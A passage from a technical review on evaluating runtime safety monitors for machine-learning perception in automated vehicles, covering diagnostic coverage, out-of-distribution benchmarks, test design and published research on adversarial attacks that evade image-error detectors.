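But many model errors are harmless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that a realistic list of faults has to distinguish a missed pedestrian from a missed bicycle, and a 5-degree error in an object's orientation from a 10-degree error. They expect the list to depend on each system's safety requirements and doubt that a standard one will appear soon.

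Measuring diagnostic coverage also requires grouping errors into events. Suppose the braking model misses the same child in 20 consecutive images. A detector that raises an alarm on only one of them has caught 5% of the wrong images, whichever one it is. An alarm on the first image may be enough to prevent the accident, but by the last image the car has travelled another nine metres. The useful denominator for this function is therefore the number of occasions per hour on which the model would miss a pedestrian for long enough to prevent timely braking, which cannot be calculated from a dataset of unrelated photographs.

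### How the mix of errors changes the result

Coverage is a weighted average. If wᵢ is the share of dangerous errors that belong to type i, and cᵢ is the share of those errors that the detector catches, then

DC = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ

Take an invented detector that catches 99% of the errors caused by blurred images but only 30% of those caused by novel objects.

| Mix of dangerous errors | Calculation | Coverage |
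|---|---|---|
| **80% blur, 20% novel objects** | 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.30 | 85% |
| **50% blur, 50% novel objects** | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.30 | 65% |

The detector and its threshold are identical in both rows. To reach the medium level of 90%, blur would have to cause at least 87% of the errors. Hardware coverage is also a weighted average, but its weights come from failure rates that vary little from car to car. The weights for a pedestrian model depend on the season, the region and the routes people choose. If an attacker can choose the type of error, no fixed weighting is meaningful.

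The differences between error types can be as large in real experiments. Dario and colleagues tested their monitor of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges on runway images to which they had added various kinds of damage. On the original test images, it rejected about 20% of those on which the runway detector made an error. With medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, it rejected only 16% of such images, and with medium defocus blur it rejected all of them. But with the defocus blur it also rejected every image on which the runway detector was right, so the 100% coverage left no working function.

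Coverage can also fall when a system gets safer, because the mix of errors changes. Suppose the 80/20 row describes 100 dangerous errors. On average, the detector misses 0.8 of the blur errors and 14 of the novel-object errors, for a total of 14.8. The developers then retrain the model on blurred images and eliminate 60 of the 80 blur errors. The remaining 40 errors are split evenly between the two types, so coverage drops from 85% to 65%, even though undetected errors fall from 14.8 to 14.2.

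### How many errors a test needs

Even with a fixed mix, somebody has to demonstrate the percentage. If the true coverage is c and the errors are independent, a detector catches n errors in a row with probability cⁿ. To show coverage of at least 99% with 95% confidence and no misses, n must be large enough that a detector with exactly 99% coverage would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

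The test therefore needs 299 dangerous errors for 99% coverage, 29 for 90% and 6 for 60%. If the detector misses one error, the requirement for 99% rises to 473.

These numbers refer to dangerous errors of the model, not test images. At 0.001 errors an hour, a car would need about 299,000 hours of driving to produce 299 of them. That is 34 years without a break, or 15 million kilometres at 50 km/h. A fleet could drive that far, but the software would have to stay the same throughout, because a retrained model makes different errors. The errors must also be independent. The 20 images of one missed child count as one error, and so, arguably, do 50 misses at the same badly lit crossing.

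Errors that trigger no alarm are also hard to find. A missed pedestrian, for example, may leave no trace unless the car hits somebody. If engineers collect errors mainly by reviewing alarms, they will overestimate coverage. If they review only alarms, their estimate will be 100% by construction, because every error they find will have triggered one. They need a way to find errors that doesn't depend on the alarms, such as having people label randomly chosen recordings or fitting a more accurate sensor to the test cars.

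One shortcut is to create errors artificially, the counterpart of fault injection. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of damage at three levels of severity to 2,212 images. This method produces thousands of model errors with little effort, but someone has to choose the kinds of damage, because no design file lists everything that can happen in front of a camera.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, try to make the choice more systematic. They borrow the idea of defect classes, such as division by zero, from software testing and propose counterparts for machine learning, such as inputs that lie outside the training distribution but inside the ODD. They then search for test images likely to expose each class. When they applied this procedure to a stop sign detector and a model that finds railway tracks, the measured performance of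 both fell, as intended. Such a test set is useful for finding weaknesses but is a poor basis for a coverage figure, because its mix of errors reflects what the testers looked for rather than how often each error occurs in operation.

### When the model and the detector fail together

The probability that a model and its detector both fail is the product of their miss rates only if the detector performs as well on the images the model gets wrong as on the bad images in its own test. Under that condition, if the model misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters and the detector misses one bad image in 100, both would fail once in 100,000 encounters.

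Suppose that a single cause defeats both model and detector in a fraction β of the dangerous errors, and that the detector catches a share c of the rest. Coverage is then

DC = (1 − β) × c

With c = 99% and β = 10%, coverage is 89.1%, and the undetected share rises from 1% to 10.9%. Even a detector that caught every error outside the β share would reach 99% coverage only if β were 1% or less. Part 6 of IEC 61508 contains a method for estimating the effect of common-cause failures, but IEC (2010) describes it as applying to hardware-related failures, and the method has no entry for two neural networks that fail on the same inputs.

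A model and its detector can share a blind spot if they are trained on the same data. For example, if the labellers consistently left wheelchair users unlabelled, the model learns to treat them as background, and the detector learns that scenes containing them are normal. On the road, the model then misses a wheelchair user and the detector does not flag the image. Testing will also miss the problem if the same people labelled the test data.

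A detector can also inherit the model's weaknesses through shared features. Henriksson and colleagues saved their image classifiers at every tenth round of training and tested the detectors on each version. The detectors' performance rose and fell almost linearly with the classifier's accuracy, so a detector of this kind helps least when the model is poor.

The runway experiment gives more mixed evidence. Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads the model's own activations, and concluded that this link makes the monitor sensitive to whatever disturbs the model. The results for random noise support this conclusion, since the monitor rejected 20% of the erroneous images in the original test set but only 6% under medium or heavy noise. However, the share rose to 34% under strong brightness changes and stayed between 16% and 27% for most other kinds of damage. Sharing features does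 not guarantee that two components fail together, and β has to be measured separately for each type of error.

Independent sensors and separately collected training data should reduce β. Neither brings it to zero, since fog can degrade both a camera and a LiDAR, and two teams may both leave wheelchair users out of their data.

### Whether the measure should apply to model errors

Aravantinos and Schlicht argue for extending diagnostic coverage to neural networks. They discuss uncertainty estimates, but the argument applies to any detector with a threshold. A fault is either present or absent, so a safety engineer need only choose a threshold, run the detector on a test set and count the faults it catches, without knowing what an uncertainty of 0.7 means. They call this the most promising direction for the field, partly because it avoids the difficult question of whether the uncertainty values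 are realistic.

They also address the most obvious objection, that runtime diagnostics normally deal with random failures, whereas software fails systematically, giving the same output for the same input every time. They answer that a network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian a few pixels further left, and no engineer can predict which images it will miss. They compare this to hardware, where failures also seem random because nobody can observe the differences between seemingly identical situations.

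Measuring coverage for something other than hardware also has precedents. Guerin and colleagues mention "checker coverage", an older measure for systems in which one component checks another. They object that it treats each output as either right or wrong, whereas a perception model may find three pedestrians out of four.

The opposing view is that the formula applies only to hardware. The IEC 61508 definition in Schneider Electric's glossary refers explicitly to dangerous hardware failures. Slides from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center state that the hardware metrics of ISO 26262 are based on random component failures and that software has no failure rate. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) adds that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a complete specification of every function. A perception model has no specification beyond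 its training data, so nobody can list all the ways it might deviate.

A fleet operator can count failures per hour for a pedestrian model as easily as for a brake pump, so the claim that software has no failure rate is too strong if it means that nobody can count them. But the measured rate describes the model together with the places where people drove it, and it may not hold elsewhere. The analogy with random hardware failures works for a single unpredictable image but not for a fleet, because the model's errors are correlated across cars in a way that failures of worn-out parts usually are not. If low sun at a certain crossing hides pedestrians from the model in one car, it can do the same in every car with that software.

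An input detector can have ordinary diagnostic coverage in one part of its job, detecting camera faults such as dead pixels, stuck rows and frozen images. Engineers can list these faults, estimate their rates and inject them into recorded video, and a check on the raw image may catch many of them. Engineers can then use the resulting percentage in the single-point fault metric, as they would for any other mechanism. The metric does not count a pedestrian missed while the hardware is working, because its denominator is the hardware's failure rate.

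For functional insufficiencies, a percentage from a test can still be useful evidence under ISO 21448 if the test conditions are reported with it. For example, another engineer can check the claim that a detector caught 290 of 300 misses in low sun with a specific version of the model. Reporting the same result as "97% diagnostic coverage" suggests a generality that the test doesn't support.

### Measures that could replace coverage

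Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for monitors, each averaged over the operational design domain (ODD). The safety gain is how much safer the monitor makes the system. The residual hazard is the difference in safety between the monitored system and one with a perfect model. The availability cost is how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to do its job. To calculate these measures, engineers must assign a safety score and a mission score to the consequences of each prediction, so they have to state how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian in the road than one on the pavement.

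The safety gain can be negative if alarms cause more harm than they prevent. Diagnostic coverage cannot capture this, which is a serious gap for a function where unnecessary braking is itself a hazard.

Dario and colleagues use a simple version in which every wrong image counts equally. Without monitors, the runway detector made errors on 20.2% of the original test images. Three monitors together reduced the residual hazard to 10.5%, a coverage of about 48%, but also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same framework to a driving monitor, assuming that the samples cover the ODD well. The framework's results depend heavily on that assumption, and Guerin and colleagues themselves warn that they hold only for one model in one ODD.

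Railway engineers have considered a target per demand instead of per hour. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that the safe.trAIn research project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for train perception. If a demand means an obstacle on the track, a model that misses 10% of obstacles would need a detector that catches 90% of those misses, and a model that misses 2% would need one that catches half. The target and the model's miss rate determine the required detection rate, so engineers don't have to fit it into a band of 60%, 90% or 99%.

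For road vehicles, a residual error rate per scenario would serve a similar purpose. If the model makes eₛ dangerous errors per hour in scenario s and the detector catches a share cₛ of them, the remaining rate is

rₛ = eₛ × (1 − cₛ)

| Scenario (invented figures) | Dangerous errors per hour | Share caught | Remaining errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear daylight** | 0.0002 | 30% | 0.00014 |
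| **Low sun** | 0.01 | 95% | 0.0005 |

The car is more dangerous in low sun, even though the detector looks far better there. If the car drives in low sun 10% of the time, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.00014 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 0.00018 per hour. In a region where the share is 30%, the rate rises to about 0.00025 per hour. An engineer can update the estimate for the new region without repeating the tests, as long as low sun causes the same kinds of error there.

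Keeping the scenarios separate does not reduce the evidence needed. To confirm the daylight figure of 0.00014 per hour with 95% confidence, a test fleet would have to drive about 21,400 hours in clear daylight without an undetected dangerous error, assuming such errors occur independently and at a constant rate within the scenario. Every additional scenario needs its own test hours, and the hours for rare scenarios, such as a first snowfall, take the longest to collect.

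## Whether benchmark results carry over to operation

Driving enough hours to test a detector in every scenario is slow and expensive, so most published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are public collections of images with a fixed scoring procedure. A benchmark measures how well a method separates one set of images from another. An engineer who needs a figure for a car in traffic also has to know how much of that performance carries over to images outside the benchmark. Experiments that tested this often found large drops in performance.

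### Building a benchmark

According to *OpenOOD* (2022), researchers commonly treat one entire dataset as normal and several datasets that share none of its categories as abnormal. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, for instance, they mix new CIFAR-10 photographs with images of house numbers, textures and landscapes, and check whether the detector gives higher scores to the images from outside CIFAR-10.

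Small choices can make this test far too easy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the benchmark, removed 1,203 images from one "abnormal" dataset because they overlapped with CIFAR, and left out two datasets from earlier work because their images contained obvious artefacts. Some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors' settings on the test images, so the new version supplies separate abnormal images for tuning. This is fairer, but it still assumes that designers have some abnormal inputs to tune on.

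The benchmark also separates "near" from "far" abnormal images. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes, which look quite different from the training images. A car is likely to encounter both kinds. For example, an unfamiliar vehicle resembles the training data much more closely than a camera image full of static does.

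### What AUROC and FPR95 hide

Most benchmark results come as one of two numbers. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal images. (Zhang and colleagues use it in this sense, and not for the miss rate that some papers report under the same name.)

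In a hypothetical comparison, detector A scores 90% of abnormal images above every normal image but cannot separate the other 10% from normal images. Detector B gives all abnormal images the same score, and 5% of normal images score higher.

| | AUROC | FPR95 | Detection rate at one false alarm per 108,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| **Detector B** | 95% | 5% | 0% |

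At 30 images a second, one false alarm an hour is one per 108,000 images. If a car can tolerate no more than that, detector A is usable, but detector B would never catch anything. The two have the same AUROC, and B has a much better FPR95. AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, and those below 1 in 108,000 contribute less than 0.001 percentage points to it. FPR95 describes performance at a single threshold, which for most detectors is far outside the range a vehicle could use.

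The test sets are also too small to measure such low rates. OpenOOD v1.5 has 9,000 normal test images for CIFAR-10 and 45,000 for ImageNet. A detector that averages one false alarm per 108,000 images would probably raise none on either set, and a detector with several times that rate might also raise none.

### Results on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors whose scores are explained in an earlier section, and of ASH, which removes most of a layer's activations before the network calculates its output.

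| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum softmax** | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| **Energy** | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| **Nearest neighbours** | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| **ASH** | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

Of these five methods, nearest neighbours ranked first on the near CIFAR-10 images but fell behind the plain softmax score on the near ImageNet images. ASH rose from last place on the CIFAR-10 group to first on the ImageNet group. The Mahalanobis distance did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 but little better than guessing on the near ImageNet group. Because the ranking changes between two collections of ordinary photographs, a good result on either is weak evidence for choosing a detector to put in a car.

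All the detectors had difficulty with the near ImageNet group. The 78.2% for ASH means that it rated a normal image as more abnormal than an abnormal one in more than a fifth of comparisons. Training the classifier on mixtures of distorted images raised the figure to 82.2%, although that training method was not developed to improve OOD detection.

### New objects and changed conditions

The standard OpenOOD tests cover only new categories, but driving conditions also change, with fog, darkness or a dirty lens. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a "full-spectrum" version that includes 10,000 corrupted images, with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity, as well as images in other styles and newly collected photographs. They count all of these as normal, because a classifier should still recognise a blurred dog as a dog. This version was a serious challenge for every method they tested.

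Other researchers label the same kind of image the opposite way. Guérin and colleagues, for example, used blurred, brightened and pixelated photographs as abnormal inputs. An alarm on a blurred photograph of a dog is therefore a false alarm in one test and a correct detection in the other.

For a vehicle, the right label for an input depends on whether the ODD includes it and on whether the model handles it correctly. These two criteria often disagreed in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues. The ODD excludes fog, but the model still found the runway correctly in 71% of images with the heaviest simulated fog. The monitor, which measured brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, rejected 96% of the images on which the model was wrong and 94% of those on which it was right. It therefore detected fog very well, but its alarms carried practically no information about whether the model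 had made a mistake.

### Road-anomaly benchmarks

In driving benchmarks, the detector scores every pixel so that it can locate an unexpected object in an otherwise ordinary street. Fishyscapes has one set based on Lost and Found, a collection of real images with small obstacles on the road, and another made by pasting foreign objects into Cityscapes street scenes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has two tracks. The anomaly track contains 100 images, and its targets are objects of any previously unseen kind. The obstacle track contains 327 images, and its targets are all objects lying on the road, familiar or not, which is closer to what a braking function needs to detect.

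*AD4AD* (2026), a newer benchmark study, lists weaknesses in the older datasets. Lost and Found has little variety of roads, Fishyscapes relies on artificial anomalies, and every image in the two SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets contains an anomaly. Tests on those two datasets can therefore measure how many normal pixels a detector flags around an anomaly, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a road with nothing unusual in view, where a car spends nearly all its time.

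The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) includes a newer dataset, Spotting the Unexpected, which tests anomaly detection in three-dimensional scenes. But *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still compares its method with others on two older datasets, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan.

The scoring rules can affect results even more than the images do. Road benchmarks usually score only the road and pavement. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tested the PixOOD detector on the 1,203 Lost and Found test images with and without this restriction. PixOOD compares small patches of the image with stored examples of known categories, and it ranked first on Lost and Found when the paper was written. The table includes average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged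 pixels that belong to an anomaly, averaged over thresholds.

| Area scored | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Road and pavement only** | 87.5% | 1.8% |
| **Whole image** | 0.2% | 70.5% |

Both rows use the same detector and images. The results differ because of false alarms on buildings, trees and sky. A designer could make the car ignore alarms from those areas, but the car would then need to know where the road is. That usually requires another learned model, which may fail in the same scene.

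Even at a false-positive rate of 1.8% per pixel, the detector wrongly flags about 9,500 pixels in an image of about 2.1 million if road and pavement fill a quarter of it. The benchmark score doesn't show whether this would cause a false alarm in every image or in very few, because that depends on how the flagged pixels cluster and how many the monitor requires to raise an alarm.

De Martino and colleagues also used OSDaR-AR, a railway dataset of 1,800 real scenes with artificial obstacles inserted. Its evaluation covers the whole image. The best average precision was 57%, with an FPR95 of 30%, on images 1,792 pixels wide. At 640 pixels, the same version of the detector had an average precision of only 11% and an FPR95 of 56%. Another version did better at that width, with an average precision of 40% and an FPR95 of 37%, and processed 75 images a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle.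 The 87.5% on Lost and Found came from images 2,048 pixels wide, so the speed measured at 640 pixels does not apply to it.

### One detector on four driving datasets

A direct way to test whether results carry over is to keep the same model and detector and test them in a different place. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, using three networks that assign a category to every pixel. All three were trained on Cityscapes, which consists mostly of German city scenes. For each pixel, the detector calculated the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and typical correct outputs for the predicted category, and rejected the pixel if the distance was too large.

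They measure error as risk, which is one minus the intersection over union (the area where prediction and label overlap, divided by the area covered by either). Their example requirement is that risk must not exceed 15% and at least half the pixels must remain after rejection. They call the remaining share "coverage", which is unrelated to diagnostic coverage. Each cell below gives the risk before rejection, then the share of pixels rejected to reach 15% risk.

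| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, ResNet | DeepLab, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cityscapes, new cities** | 17.5%, 0.8% lost | 19.1%, 1.3% lost | 20.0%, 1.8% lost |
| **KITTI-360, Karlsruhe** | 27.2%, 13.8% lost | 25.3%, 6.5% lost | 29.1%, 53.6% lost |
| **A2D2, south-east Germany** | 40.6%, 99.7% lost | 31.2%, 57.3% lost | 47.2%, 99.99% lost |
| **BDD100K, United States** | 53.1%, 99.9% lost | 42.6%, 99.4% lost | 52.4%, 99.9% lost |
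| **BDD100K, Israel** | 54.9%, 99.8% lost | 42.7%, 99.9% lost | 58.0%, 99.99% lost |

On KITTI-360, rejection was clearly worthwhile for two of the networks. For the DeepLab network with ResNet, it reduced risk by about ten percentage points while discarding 6.5% of the pixels. On BDD100K, no network could meet the risk limit without discarding nearly all pixels. Even the best network could keep half of them only if the limit were raised to 28.6%.

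The detector got worse along with the networks. Its AUROC for the DeepLab network with ResNet fell from 88% on the new Cityscapes images to 69% on A2D2 and the Israeli images. On several datasets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk, because the detector removed a larger share of the correctly classified pixels than of the misclassified ones. PSPNet was the best of the three networks on Cityscapes, but the DeepLab network with ResNet was the best on all the other datasets.

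Distance from the training cities does not explain all of this, since A2D2 also comes from Germany and has a similar forward-facing camera. Henriksson and colleagues suspect that A2D2's finer categories contributed, so some of the "errors" may only reflect differences between the two labelling schemes. They also varied the threshold over each image's own range of distances, which they say is infeasible while driving. This makes the results look better than they would in service, where a car would need one threshold fixed in advance.

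### Detecting unusual inputs or detecting errors

These results all depend on what the testers count as a success. Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is the wrong target for a safety monitor. They first object that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They cite a finding that new images almost never lie between the training images in a mathematical sense, so only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. Having people label the outliers does not solve this, because an image that looks strange to a person may be easy for the network.

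Guérin and colleagues argue that a clear boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs would not help much, since a model gets some OOD inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. The ImageNet classifier in OpenOOD v1.5, for example, labels only 76% of the normal test images correctly, yet the benchmark counts an alarm on any of the other 24% as a false alarm. Guérin and colleagues propose scoring a monitor on how well it detects the model's errors, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. This needs no new data, because anyone with labelled images can run the model and see where it is wrong.

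The three measures that Guerin and colleagues introduced make the difference visible. In the simplest case, where every wrong image counts equally, they are shares of all the images tested:

- Safety gain = wrong results that the monitor rejects / all images
- Residual hazard = wrong results that it accepts / all images
- Availability cost = correct results that it rejects / all images

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. Take an invented test of 1,000 images.

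| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar images** | 30 | 870 |
| **OOD images** | 20 | 80 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects the 100 OOD images and nothing else. Suppose an imperfect error detector rejects 25 of the errors on familiar images and 10 of the errors on OOD images, along with 25 correct results on familiar images and 20 on OOD images.

| | OOD images detected | False alarms on familiar images | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
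|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect OOD detector** | 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| **Imperfect error detector** | 30% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% |

An OOD benchmark would rank the first detector far ahead. The second leaves half as much hazard and rejects fewer correct results.

The choice of target also affects how to build a monitor. Guérin and colleagues found that their classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. They then fitted the monitor that encloses training activations in boxes, once with all the training images and once without those 127. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision, the share of alarms that were correct. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, uses the same target and judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions,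 whatever their source.

### Why error detection still needs unknown conditions

Tests of error detection also have a gap, because a test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains few errors caused by snow, glare or strange objects. A monitor can score well on such a set and still fail in a blizzard. Guérin and colleagues accept this point and recommend adding OOD samples to the tests, which they say researchers rarely do. Ferreira and colleagues go further and recommend testing every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch errors from one threat and miss those from another. Under this approach, testers include OOD inputs but score the monitor on whether it detects the model's errors.

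In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) build such test cases systematically. They add haze and blur to pictures of road signs at several strengths and in every combination, then measure the sign classifier's accuracy at each setting. They label the images by that accuracy and train the monitor to predict the label. In one example, accuracy above 90% means normal operation and accuracy below 20% means an emergency stop. The monitor thus learns which simulated conditions reduce this particular classifier's accuracy, but nothing about conditions that weren't simulated. Because the labels describe whole groups of images, it also can't pick out the individual signs, up to one in ten, that the classifier may still misread in "normal" conditions.

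The strongest reason to keep a separate check on the operating conditions is that a correct answer outside the ODD may be luck. In the runway test, Dario and colleagues used a monitor that checked only whether the aircraft was inside the permitted landing cone. It rejected about 20% of the images, and the model had been right on more than three-quarters of those. The evaluation counts these rejections of correct answers as an availability cost of 15.9%. But the manufacturer would have promised nothing outside the cone, and an aircraft that keeps to its ODD would avoid most of these rejections. Error detection is the better target inside the ODD, but outside it the monitor should raise an alarm whether or not the model is right. Tests therefore have to report the two cases separately.

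### From images to accidents

Counting errors image by image can still be badly misleading. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with automatic emergency braking and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times, with up to 220 images per run and disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor checked image contrast and looked for sudden jumps in the detected objects, and any alarm stopped the car.

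| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images with a detection error** | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| **Accidents and driving time** | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured per image, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and rejected few good images. In simulated driving, it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so even a low false-alarm rate per image caused a large loss of driving time per trip. The simulation overstates this loss somewhat, because a real car could start moving again. It also overstates the monitor's safety benefit, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

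The same team saw a similar gap with a drone that had to choose an emergency landing area. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate area separately, but about a third when they scored the area the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good area can make the outcome worse if no other safe area is available, and scoring areas separately doesn't account for this.

### What an operational test needs

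The test data should come from the ODD, in known proportions. Public datasets seldom allow this. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the training images in a runway-detection dataset lay inside their landing cone. Henriksson and colleagues had to match image identifiers across two parts of BDD100K to find out where the street scenes came from. A manufacturer would divide the ODD by factors such as light, weather, road type and region, estimate how much driving falls into each combination, and sample drives in those proportions.

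Rare conditions need extra test drives, so the engineer has to reweight the results to match normal driving. Suppose low sun makes up 10% of normal driving time but half of the test time. If the detector raises two false alarms an hour in low sun and 0.1 otherwise, the plain average over the test is 1.05 an hour, but the rate for normal driving is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29. Some conditions will still be missing because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, certain data is too expensive or dangerous to collect. Simulated or staged scenes can fill part of the gap, provided the test report lists their results separately from those of real drives.

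The test should count both false alarms and missed pedestrians by event instead of by image. A false-alarm rate of 1% per image means 1,080 flagged images in an hour, which could be a single 36-second stretch of glare or 1,080 separate interruptions. Both cases have the same FPR95 but affect a passenger very differently.

Finally, the test drives should take place after the developers have finalised the model, the detector and the threshold. A random split of one recording campaign puts the same roads, season and cameras in both the development and test data. Later drives include new vehicles, road works and different weather, as well as changes in the car itself. Hodge and colleagues, for example, mention sensor mountings that degrade and let the camera vibrate more. Published benchmarks do little to prevent overfitting to the test data, because researchers have been comparing methods on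 the same few hundred SegmentMeIfYouCan images since 2021 and can favour designs that happen to suit them. Similarly, once a manufacturer's engineers have used a set of drives to adjust the threshold, they need newer drives to test the result.

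## Attacks designed to get past the detector

Even a careful test on new drives exposes a detector only to weather, roads and objects that don't react to it. An attacker can study the detector and design an input to evade it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A detector may therefore catch every attack in its test set and still miss an adaptive one.

Suppose the attacker starts with an image x whose correct answer is y. The model's answer is f(x), the detector's score is s(x) and its threshold is t. The attacker needs an altered image x′ that meets three conditions:

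- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the change stays within a set limit
- f(x′) ≠ y, so the model is wrong
- s(x′) ≤ t, so no alarm sounds

An attacker needs only one image that gets past the detector. If a detector catches 99% of altered images, an attacker who can test candidates privately will use one of the other 1%. In most experiments, ε limits the change to each pixel value. A limit of 8/255 allows a shift of up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people rarely notice.

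*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses a suitable measure for these attacks, the joint success rate. This is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the attack turns into errors without triggering the detector. If an attack causes errors on 90% of these images and the detector misses 20% of those errors, the joint success rate is 18%.

*HALO* (2025) explains that an attacker can make an OOD detector score an abnormal input as normal, or raise a false alarm on a normal input. The second attack doesn't require the model to make any mistake.

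### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) was the first broad test of whether attackers can get past detectors. It examined ten detection methods from seven papers and considered three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The third knows everything, including the detector's internal parameters. The third attacker got past all ten detectors, although two of them made attacks noticeably harder on simple images.

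Weak attacks had made some of these detectors look far better than they were. One detector, a second neural network applied to the model's inner layers, detected 99% of the images produced by two simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack by someone unaware of the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. An attacker who knew the detector defeated it completely. The changes to the images had to be 34% larger than without a detector, but they were still invisible.

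Another detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and altered images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images, where pixels are nearly always black in ordinary images but slightly brighter in altered ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such black border.

The detector that was hardest to evade used the variance of predictions under Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of attacks by someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. They worked out why their search was getting stuck, redesigned it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly robust detector. The successful attack needed changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though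 people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called the detector the only defence they had not completely broken.

Keeping the detector secret helped little. An attacker who knows only the detector's design can train a copy on different data, attack the copy, and use the resulting images against the original. In a test on images of handwritten digits, 98% of these attacks worked against one detector. A car maker should expect attackers to know at least the design, because anyone can buy the car and take it apart.

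### Retraining the detector

An obvious response is to collect the attacks that got through and train the detector on them. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) tested this with a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the model's logits change. Its designers had reported that it detected 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Hosseini and colleagues altered images so that their logits resembled those of ordinary images, both with and without the noise. They then trained a new detector on these altered images and attacked that one too.

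| Detector and attack | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| **Original detector, standard attack** | up to 99.9% |
| **Original detector, imitation attack** | at most 2.2% |
| **Detector trained on imitations, same attack** | 62.7% |
| **Detector trained on imitations, new attack aimed at it** | 1.7% |
| **Detector retrained repeatedly, new attack aimed at it** | 2.9% |

A detector that produced random scores would catch 5% of the attacks at this threshold. The last two rows are below that, so the detector scored the altered images as more normal than normal images. According to Hosseini and colleagues, this happens because the detector relies on a property the model doesn't need in order to classify well, so an attacker can adjust that property and still make the model give the wrong answer.

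### Adaptive tests that were too weak

In 2017 hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They selected thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, including both detectors and classifiers meant to resist attack. They made the selection before attacking any of the defences and reported every result, so the thirteen weren't chosen for being easy to break. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published figures.

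Some of the published tests had failed because the designers reused an attack built for an older defence. Others had failed because the designers used an attack that searched for images that scored well on a measure only loosely related to success, so even a perfect search could end with an image that didn't fool anything. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only known techniques.

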